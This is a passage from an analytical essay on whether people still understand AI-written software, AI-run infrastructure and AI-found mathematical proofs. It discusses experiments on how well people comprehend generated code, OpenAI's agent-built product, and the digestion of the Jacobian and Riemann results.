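Frank Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, distinguishes two ways the gap can grow. A newcomer who hands every problem to an AI model never forms a theory of the system. An experienced engineer can have a good theory that goes out of date because the system changes in ways the engineer did not work out.

Ginac gives an invented example of the second. An engineer built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments, including a check that prevents duplicate charges. Over six months, she approves AI-written changes that rework the retries, and every test passes. Then customers start to see duplicate charges. Relying on what she knows of the code, she goes quickly and confidently to the wrong place, her own check, which works as intended. The fault is in one of the changes, which moved the step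 that gives each payment its identifying key, so every retry now arrives with a new key and looks like a new payment.

The engineer in this story still knows the system she built, but she never learned how the new retries work, so that knowledge is expertise never held rather than expertise lost. A company that relies on its experienced staff for recovery may therefore find that their knowledge describes an earlier system. Ginac also thinks the two mechanisms make each other worse, since newcomers would normally learn from the experienced engineers, who have now stopped working changes out themselves. But Ginac offers no data for the framework and calls this compounding effect an open question.

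Agents can rewrite a program quickly, so it has become very easy to start afresh, as Naur advised. Ginac points out that using an agent this way defeats the purpose, because Naur wanted a new team to build its own theory by solving the problem itself. A team that has an agent regenerate the code does not build that theory.

### OpenAI's agent-written product

In *Harness engineering*, Ryan Lopopolo (2026) describes a product that a small team at OpenAI built under the rule that no person would write any of its code. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the application, tests, documentation, internal tools, and the first file of instructions for agents working on it. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and five months later the repository contained about a million lines. By then, three engineers had directed most of the work and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests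 (proposed changes to shared code), and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The team later grew to seven engineers. Lopopolo estimates that they built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand.

People on the team may review changes but don't have to, and they have gradually handed almost all review to other agents. An agent can now reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video showing that the fix works, and merge the change. It involves a person only when something requires judgement.

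The team arranged the repository primarily for the agent to read. An agent working on a task can use only what it finds there, not decisions that engineers reached in a chat thread, so the team moved such knowledge into files. A map of about 100 lines points to design documents, plans, decision logs, and grades for the quality of each part. The engineers preferred technologies often called boring, because these are common in models' training data. They sometimes had the agent write its own version of a small library instead of depending on outside code with obscure behaviour. Each area of the product has the same fixed layers, dependencies between layers may run in only one direction, and automatic checks reject code that breaks these rules. Lopopolo accepts code that people would find stylistically odd, provided it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agent runs.

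Most of these measures would also help a human newcomer. In *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's account, Birgitta Böckeler (2026) observes that what is good for people keeps turning out to be good for AI. But this overlap is not guaranteed. If agents someday worked better with code that people find hard to follow, engineers who optimise only for agents would have no reason to keep code readable.

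The project is also an unplanned test of Naur's view. Each run of the agent is in a similar position to the second compiler group, with the full text, plenty of documentation and no colleague who remembers the design. The runs add working features, which counts against the idea that documents can never convey enough for someone to extend a program. But the agents also copied whatever patterns they found, including poor ones, and the code gradually got worse. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote down its preferences as rules and set agents to search for violations. The decay resembles what happened to the compiler, although this team caught it within weeks. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well such a codebase holds together over years.

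The engineers can presumably explain the overall structure, since they imposed it, but Lopopolo reports no test of whether anyone can explain the rest. Böckeler notes that his account also leaves out how the team verified what the software does, and that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. In a later interview, *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, Aakash asks Lopopolo why he calls code a liability, and he answers that companies have been protective of code because it was the most expensive thing for them to produce. If so, making code cheap to produce also removes one of their reasons for keeping people who understand it.

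The project supports premise 1 insofar as it produced a large system that may contain many parts nobody understands. It is weak evidence that people depend on such systems, because in February 2026 the product was an internal beta and OpenAI would have survived without it.

### Experiments on generated code

Several experiments have measured how much people understand after working with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a Python library that was new to them, Trio, which is for running several operations at once. Half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group did not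 finish the tasks significantly faster.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Those who repeatedly had the AI fix their errors averaged 24 percent on the quiz, while those who had it generate code and then worked to understand that code averaged 86 percent. These averages are rough, with only about 26 people spread over the six patterns, and people chose their own approach. Still, they suggest that having AI generate code doesn't by itself prevent learning. The quiz also tested knowledge of a library that other people already understood and had documented, not of a system the participants had made.

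Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested 54 computer science students on their own code. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses, on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered at most five lines of generic code at a time, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. All the students then answered twelve questions about their programs, seeing only short extracts of the code.

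| What the questions tested | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names used in their code | 70% | 79% |
| Telling their own code from an equivalent version | 59% | 96% |
| Saying what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is in the second row, where agent users did little better than chance at choosing between the two versions. This shows they had not absorbed their code. But people can repair a program without remembering its exact wording, so the gap in explaining what code is for is more serious.

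The groups scored almost the same on the measure in the last row, which is closest to the test of understanding used here. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still learned how the website behaved. Scores of about 75 percent leave plenty of room for a difference to appear, but each student answered only about three such questions, and the margin of error is wide enough to hide a gap of up to roughly 18 percentage points.

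In a final task, participants had 20 minutes to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. They had to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and add a reset button. The agent users did about as well as the others. In the researchers' statistical model, two effects appear to cancel out. Agent users started from better code, which raised their scores by about 18 points, but understood it less well, which lowered them by about 20. The researchers did not assign levels of comprehension at random, so this split is suggestive at best. It is consistent with comprehension debt, in which good code hides the effects of poor understanding for a while.

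Neither experiment compared generated code with code written by someone else, which is what a maintainer usually faces. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on both kinds and on code they had written themselves. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The tasks were to strip a line break from a text, convert percentages to grades, and calculate an invoice. The experimenters then planted errors, such as changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition, in the participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code.

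| Code | Errors found | Average time spent | Adjusted time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had produced with AI somewhat less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code they had never seen. They evidently learn something about the code by requesting, judging and integrating it. Participants who copied the task description into the chat and pasted the answer back took longer to find errors.

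Companies have long used records of who wrote their software to estimate who understands it. One measure based on these records is the *truck factor*, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Wheeler cites a study in which about two-thirds of 133 popular software projects had a truck factor of two or less, so many projects already depended on one or two people's understanding before agents arrived. Wheeler argues that when an agent writes code and a person merges it, the record is no longer evidence of whether that person understands it. This claim is too strong for the kind of work Oertel and colleagues studied, since their participants understood generated code much better than code written by a stranger. It may well be right for people who approve changes without reading them, and the record looks the same in both cases.

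Measured in time, the debt in this experiment was small. Participants took about 25 minutes to write a program alone and 15 with AI, so they saved ten minutes and later lost half a minute. But they also missed more errors, and an error that reaches users can waste far more than ten minutes. Memory may explain part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 percent of those in the generated code. Such memories fade, so the advantage of self-written code might shrink after a few months.

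In both experiments, people who rated their understanding higher generally did understand more, although writers on comprehension debt often worry that people don't notice it. Agent users in the Balepur study recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent. Ten participants told Oertel and colleagues that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them called this "a problem for my future self". If that attitude is common, measuring comprehension debt will not be enough to make people reduce it.

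The participants in all three experiments worked alone on small programs, used models much weaker than those now available, and took the tests soon afterwards. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model could lower understanding, because people would need to correct it less, or raise it, because its code might be closer to what they expected. Nobody has yet given a team a large agent-written system for several months and then tested what the team could explain and change without AI. That experiment would provide direct evidence about premise 3. The existing experiments show people failing to learn things they could have learned, which is evidence for the weak form.

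### Unread and unreadable code

The gap would be much harder to close if agents wrote in a style too difficult for most programmers. In *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 5,027 Python files from changes that agents made to popular open-source projects. Their tool sorts a program's constructs into six levels, like those used for foreign-language learners. A simple "if" statement is at the lowest level, and a metaclass, which is code that controls how other code defines new types of object, is at the highest.

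The tool could analyse 3,441 of the files. Just over 90 percent of the constructs the agents had added were at the two basic levels, and about 1.5 percent were at the two most advanced. In projects with both human and agent contributors, the two groups' code was broadly similar, with basic constructs making up more than 88 percent of each. Seventy-nine changes were much harder because they contained unusually many advanced constructs, in one case 339.

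The sample leaves out Codex and Claude Code, two widely used agents, because their changes appear under the names of the people using them. It also contains only changes that maintainers had accepted, and maintainers may have rejected the most confusing ones. More importantly, simple constructs can add up to a complicated system, and Temkulkiat and colleagues measured the constructs but not the design. Within those limits, they found no sign that agents write in a style that people can't learn to read.

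The larger obstacle is quantity. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, in a 2009 study of code reviews, found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for a single reviewer. Suppose that an engineer reads at between that rate and twice that rate. OpenAI's million lines would then take

1,000,000 ÷ 400 = 2,500 hours, or 1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000 hours.

At 1,600 working hours a year, one person would need between a year and a half and a little over three years to read all the code. Seven engineers who did nothing else could finish in 9 to 18 weeks, which would be expensive, but a large company could easily afford it. The code is unread because the team decided that reading it all was not worth the money, and the team could still decide to read it.

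However, the code would keep growing in the meantime. If a project adds g lines a month, and each reader covers r lines an hour for h hours a month, the number of full-time readers it needs to keep up is

N = g ÷ (r × h).

The OpenAI project grew by about 200,000 lines a month. Reading the new code would have taken four to eight people working 133 hours a month each, more than the three who directed most of the project. Ten times the output would require 38 to 75 readers, and a hundred times would require 375 to 750. If output doubled every year and the number of readers stayed the same, a team that could read everything today could read only an eighth of the new code after three years. The weak form could therefore turn into the time-limited strong form even if no single file became harder to read.

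These figures are rough. The million lines include documentation and tests, which may be quicker to read than the application, but the monthly figure counts only how much the repository grew, and agents also rewrote existing code. The reading rate may also be higher for someone who can ask an AI model to explain each file, though checking the explanations against the code takes time.

Reading every line would also not be enough to understand the system. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study missed a third of the errors in unfamiliar programs, even though each program did only one small job and came with a description. In a large program, readers also have to understand how the parts interact. A thousand files can form 499,500 pairs, and the duplicate charges in Ginac's story came from an interaction between code that creates a key and code that checks it. Strict layers like those in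 OpenAI's project help because they rule out most of the possible connections. Readers also have to work out why the code is as it is, which Naur's second compiler group failed to do even after reading the program text.

People don't need to read every line of code written by AI agents. Programmers have always relied on operating systems and libraries they have never read, and people can still understand a system collectively as long as somebody else has read those parts. A company could reasonably start with the parts where a failure would do the most harm and leave the rest unread, but identifying those parts already requires some understanding of the whole system.

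### Infrastructure

The best-documented cases of AI designing or running infrastructure come from technology companies' own data centres and websites. There is little public evidence on whether agents have designed the control software of power grids, water systems or railways, and even less on whether the operators of those systems understand it.

Google uses a scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps the best versions to change further. Thompson used the same basic loop, but to produce a pattern of transistors instead of program code.

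The rule decides which machine in a data centre should take a new job. A machine that has run out of processing power but still has free memory wastes that memory, because no further job can use it. The rule tries to avoid such leftovers. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score.

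An engineer can explain this in a few minutes. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule favours machines whose free resources match the job's proportions. The first two terms favour machines with more room. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, because taking the job would leave it with plenty of memory and few processors. An engineer can also predict that doubling the last two terms would give balance more weight relative to room.

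Google DeepMind reported that the rule had run in Google's data centres for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict its behaviour. Here people rely on an AI-designed rule that they understand. The company did not have to trade performance for readability, as customers for the radio chips may have to. One case cannot show how often that happens, and a rule with two inputs is about as easy to explain as any such rule could be.

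AI can also run a system that people designed. Google DeepMind reported in 2018 that neural networks were directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the AI system read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. Operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. The networks' choices may be hard to explain, but the pumps and chillers were ordinary equipment. Whether operators need to understand the controller when they have to step in is a question for premise 2.

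Amazon has used agents on a much larger scale. Ginac recounts that the company reported in 2024 that its agent had moved tens of thousands of applications to a newer version of the Java programming language, saving an estimated 4,500 years of developers' work. Developers had accepted 79 percent of its automatically generated code reviews without further changes. That figure does not measure whether they understood the code, since correct code needs no changes whether or not the reviewer understands it. The agent was also updating existing applications, whose basic designs came from people.

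Amazon then had several failures that press reports linked to AI. A cloud service went down in one region in December 2025, and in March 2026 the company's online store was unavailable for about six hours. Amazon disputed the reports and blamed the December failure on an employee's misconfigured access controls. It said that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. By this account, the failures are not examples of code too obscure to repair.

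Wheeler cites broader figures from the company Faros, which tracks the work of thousands of developers. The share of changes merged with no review has risen sharply, and the number of incidents per change has tripled. These figures can't show that engineers' lack of understanding caused the incidents, because teams were also making more and larger changes. Ginac proposes a more direct test, which nobody has yet run. Researchers would assess what engineers can explain before anything fails, then compare how long they take to diagnose unfamiliar failures at companies that rely on AI to different degrees. If lack of understanding is the problem, diagnosis should take longer at companies that rely more on AI, even when alarms go off just as quickly.

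## Mathematics and science found by AI

In mathematics, people can be certain that a result is correct without being able to explain it, whereas an engineer who cannot explain a payment system usually cannot be certain that it works correctly. A computer can check every step of a proof and leave no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true, even though nobody can say why. Such a result is *verified but not understood*. Mathematicians have argued about such results for fifty years, and AI produced so many in 2026 that people can now see how quickly they come to be understood.

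### Computer proofs before modern AI

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. They did much of the first step by hand and used a computer for the second, which took more than a thousand hours of computing time.

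Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was a proof. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that a person could read it through and check it, but nobody could survey this one. Tymoczko accepted the theorem, but he thought that doing so let a kind of experiment into mathematics, because it meant trusting a computer's output. Heidari and Mohseni point out that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases. A proof found by AI may not follow any strategy that a person understands.

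The mathematician William Thurston explained the unease differently in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought few people seriously doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true. Thurston saw proofs as one way to help people understand mathematics, and he knew from experience that they can fail to do this. Early in his career he proved a string of theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought there was more to discover in it, but he had published his answers in a form that few people could learn from, when they wanted a way of thinking about the subject.

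A proof can also be short and still explain very little. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had tried to settle Herbert Robbins's conjecture that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof after about eight days of searching. A person could check each line, but the lines were long nested formulas with no visible plan. Within about five years, Bernd Dahn had published a rearranged version that a reader could follow, and Louis Kauffman had published one in a notation of nested boxes.

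### A counterexample explained in weeks

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. It holds that if such a map is reversible near every point, so that two neighbouring points never land in the same place, then it is reversible as a whole. The test for local reversibility is whether a polynomial called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

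Alpöge's map sends a point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A student can check this by hand. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the result with a proof-checking program almost immediately.

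The formulas did not show why they worked. The mathematician Terence Tao described how unlikely they look in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which he posted on his blog two days after the announcement. The determinant of such a map could have had more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, but here they all cancel. Each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been unlikely to find them.

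Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so the map from pairs (L, Q) to cubics is three-to-one. But the map is locally reversible if L and Q have no root in common. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so someone who knew which root belonged to L before the change can still identify it afterwards. Tao fixes the scale of L and Q by requiring their resultant, a number that is zero when they share a root, to equal 1.

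This map works in four dimensions, and the pairs (L, Q) don't form an ordinary flat space, so it is not yet a counterexample. Tao cuts it down to three dimensions by keeping only the cubics that satisfy one linear equation. There are essentially three types of such equation. For one of them, the remaining pairs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and writing the map in suitable coordinates gives Alpöge's formulas, apart from trivial changes.

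Tao could verify the last step by calculation but did not have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (August 2026) gives a general criterion for when such a set is ordinary space, which explains the step without using coordinates.

Other mathematicians could soon build on the explanation, which is better evidence of understanding than the explanation alone. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) extended the mechanism to every higher dimension. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how someone could have found one with very simple mathematics and no AI. Several other mathematicians used AI. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot, Claude helped Gao with the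 proofs, and *Divisors in projective bundles* credits the first geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who also found it with AI a day after the announcement. Within about eight weeks, and partly with AI's help, mathematicians had learned to explain, extend and rebuild a counterexample that nobody had understood in July.

### The October release

The Jacobian counterexample was a favourable case because it fits on three lines. Most AI proofs are much longer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as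 much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent, and others at about 45. These are probably percentages of problems rather than manuscripts, since Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 checked manuscripts, which is 44 percent of the 372 problems but 22 percent of the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within days and repaired 14 others. Readers initially had neither a computer check nor an expert's explanation for more than half of the problems.

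Number theorists worked through the most important result within two weeks. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter all lie in a strip of width 1, and according to the Riemann hypothesis they lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. The October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis rules out any of these zeros having a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x<sup>7/8</sup>. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a band of any fixed width.

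Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how experts worked through the 199-page proof. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and he and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered some of its techniques. Much of the expertise needed to read the new proof therefore already existed, as it did for the processors whose features engineers recognised from older designs.

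Another result from the release will be harder to understand. In 1970 mathematicians learned that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of the October manuscripts extends this to solutions in fractions. The 62-page manuscript relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Anyone who wants to explain the theorem has to work through all three results.

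As a rough estimate, if each of the 372 results needed four specialists for two weeks, digesting the whole release would take 2,976 weeks of work, or about 65 years for one person. The world's tens of thousands of research mathematicians could do this if they wanted to and if enough of them had the right specialities. But at three hours a result, the model's successful attempts took the equivalent of one ChatGPT Pro running for 47 days. OpenAI could make another release of the same size long before anyone finished explaining this one. The company promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results found by AI, perhaps with this in mind.

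People quickly understood two results in theoretical computer science that followed in November. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture limits how much a quantum computer can gain over an ordinary one on yes-or-no questions about mostly random inputs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on its third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

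The other result is a fast algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work. They did this before publishing, so programmers who want to use the algorithm have never had to rely on a version that nobody could explain.

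### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page announcement and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines. He had tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling that version an "unreadable travesty of slop".

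By the next day, people knew that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

1. The statement written in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Independent checking programs accept every step.

Only the first of these requires mathematical judgement, and experts had already made that judgement, because the statement was part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, which would have taken one person about 53 working years at 200 lines an hour, the rate that Kemerer and Paulk recommended for reviewing software.

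Understanding the proof took longer, though several people started work on it immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate is an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the centre line, these sums would exceed the limit somewhere, so there is no such zero. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

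The hard part is proving the upper limit, for which the proof builds long chains of objects called theta lifts, about √x of them for sums up to x, and draws on several advanced areas of number theory. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI models within two days of the announcement. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit in classical terms, but it only reduces the limit itself to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it fully proves.

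On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. He gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. The compact edition is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original. A person could read it in under three months at the same 200 lines an hour, although a line of Lean is probably harder to follow than a line of ordinary code. A week later *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that draws on all this work. It also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound, as Holtz says in her summary.

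Twelve days after the release, mathematicians could explain why the upper limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither Rubinstein nor Holtz had explained why the upper limit holds. This is the clearest case so far of a major result that is verified but not fully understood. It is weak evidence for the strong form of the argument, because twelve days is a short time. Experts took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, even though a person found it and wrote it up.

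Mathematicians also have an advantage over the engineers who maintain agent-written software, who may have to start again when an agent changes code they have only half understood. A proof does not change while someone is working through it. Sernau's group did replace this proof, but the new version proved the same theorems and was easier to study. An AI that produces an unreadable result can evidently also help to make it readable.

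Hospitals and power grids do not depend on the result either. Leech and colleagues saw no practical use even for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. At most it removes the randomness from some algorithms whose existing versions are already fast. But other mathematics does depend on such theorems. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They now hold without that assumption, but a full explanation of any of them has to include the part that nobody has yet explained.

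### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni propose that scientists track the gap between verifying a finding and understanding it. In their terms, a finding is *verified* once someone has checked it by a method the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It is *understood* once members of the community can also explain, defend and challenge it. Until then, they count a verified finding as only potential progress.

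They divide understanding into three abilities. The first is explaining a result and its limits, which they call "comprehension", a narrower sense of the word than the one used here. The second is criticising a claim and, if necessary, rejecting it. The third is keeping the skills that the work requires, so that people don't come to depend completely on one AI system. In mathematics, this third ability means reproducing the argument without the machine and applying the argument's methods to new problems. Van den Essen's paper comes close to reproducing the argument for the Jacobian counterexample in this way, and Gao's extension applies the methods to a new problem, though he had some help from Claude.

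They suggest four rules for managing the gap:

- A paper that reports a result found by AI should state whether any person can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a result nobody understands should say so.
- Funders should pay for the work of explaining such results, and universities should give credit for it.
- This work should start with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on what people decide to pursue.

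The second rule would be useful immediately. Without it, a theorem that depends on the October manuscripts may look like any other after a few rounds of citation, and nobody will know how much of the field rests on unexplained work. The first rule would be harder to apply if people treated it as a yes-or-no question. People can explain all of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis except one estimate, so it would be wrong to label the proof "understood", but "not understood" would hide how much they can explain. It would be more informative to say which steps remain unexplained, as Rubinstein does with his thirteen hypotheses.

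The rules also bind only people who accept the norms of science. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that AI companies are partly outside this system. They think that releasing machine-checkable proofs and funding people to study them supports understanding, while releasing results faster than the community can examine them hinders it. By that standard, some of what OpenAI did in October supported understanding and some hindered it.

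The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026), by Jarod Alper and fifteen others, bases its norms for using AI on the value of understanding. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) report that the Association for Human Mathematics responded to the October release by calling for a "return to a vision of science that centers human understanding". They also cite several winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who warn that if companies use open problems as a benchmark for AI, producing solutions may take priority over understanding them.

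Some mathematicians give understanding less weight. In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), Doron Zeilberger argued that even certainty would come to seem a luxury. He imagined a future paper announcing that a famous conjecture was true with probability above 0.99999 and that a full proof would cost ten billion dollars. A number theorist can also reasonably welcome a theorem for its consequences. Radziwiłł called the implications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "staggering", because most of the known consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. They follow whether or not anyone understands the proof. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann has argued more generally that scientists need only establish that an AI is reliable before relying on it. Heidari and Mohseni reply that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which they regard as an aim of science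 in its own right.

This disagreement is mostly about what mathematics is for. Zhu and colleagues argue that understanding would still be worth having if AI both produced and checked results better than people could. They may well be right, but a community can lose something valuable without losing control of anything, so their argument is not evidence for premise 2.

### AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors

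In the empirical sciences, AI can propose instruments as well as results. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. Mirrors reflect the light back, and the way the beams combine shows whether a passing wave has stretched one arm relative to the other. The change in length is far smaller than the width of a proton, so the designers have to suppress every source of noise they can, including the quantum noise of the light.

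*Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes Urania, a program that searches for better detector designs. A direct search is difficult because a component is either in the design or not, so the program can't improve the design gradually. The researchers therefore started from a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts, with adjustable properties such as reflectivity and distance. A mirror that reflects nothing is equivalent to no mirror, so the program could remove a mirror by gradually lowering its reflectivity to zero. It simulated each version, scored it by how faint a wave it could detect at the chosen frequencies, adjusted the properties to improve the score, and repeated the search from many random starting points.

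The researchers ran separate searches for different kinds of source, including supernovae and merging neutron stars. They collected more than fifty designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, in simulation. Nobody has yet built any of them.

At first, people could make little sense of the designs. Rana Adhikari, a physicist who has worked on LIGO for many years, said in *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.* (Ananthaswamy, 2025) that they had no symmetry or beauty and looked like a mess. The team then cleaned up the designs so that the parts that mattered stood out. Thompson had done something similar when he froze the cells that his circuit didn't need.

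One design has an extra three-kilometre ring between the main part of the instrument and the light sensor, where light circulates before it leaves. Adhikari's team spent months working out its purpose. They concluded that the ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari thought that people probably would not have moved so far from the accepted solution without the AI.

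Krenn, Drori and Adhikari analysed some of their designs in this way, and report that they could explain the ideas behind layouts that had seemed unorthodox. They published the whole collection online as a "zoo" for others to study, including designs that no one has yet tried to explain. As with the radio chips, the physics is known and people can simulate any change, so they need to recover only the design rationale.

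Part of the rationale for the ring was already in the physics literature, the microwave filter's fields looked like those of an ordinary transmission line, and the quasi-Riemann proof combined familiar techniques. In all three cases, people explained a machine's result by recognising something they already knew. They may not be able to explain results this way if AI comes to rely on ideas with no human precedent. The upper limit in the Riemann proof could be a test of that.

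### Control without understanding

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that AI may produce theories that predict experiments extremely well but that no person can follow. Scientists could use such a theory, but they would find it hard to argue about it, extend it or notice where it stops being valid. They might also need AI to explain it to them, and Jeannot sees no obvious way out of that dependence. He gives the example of a chess engine whose moves even grandmasters can't always explain, but he doesn't name an existing scientific theory like this.

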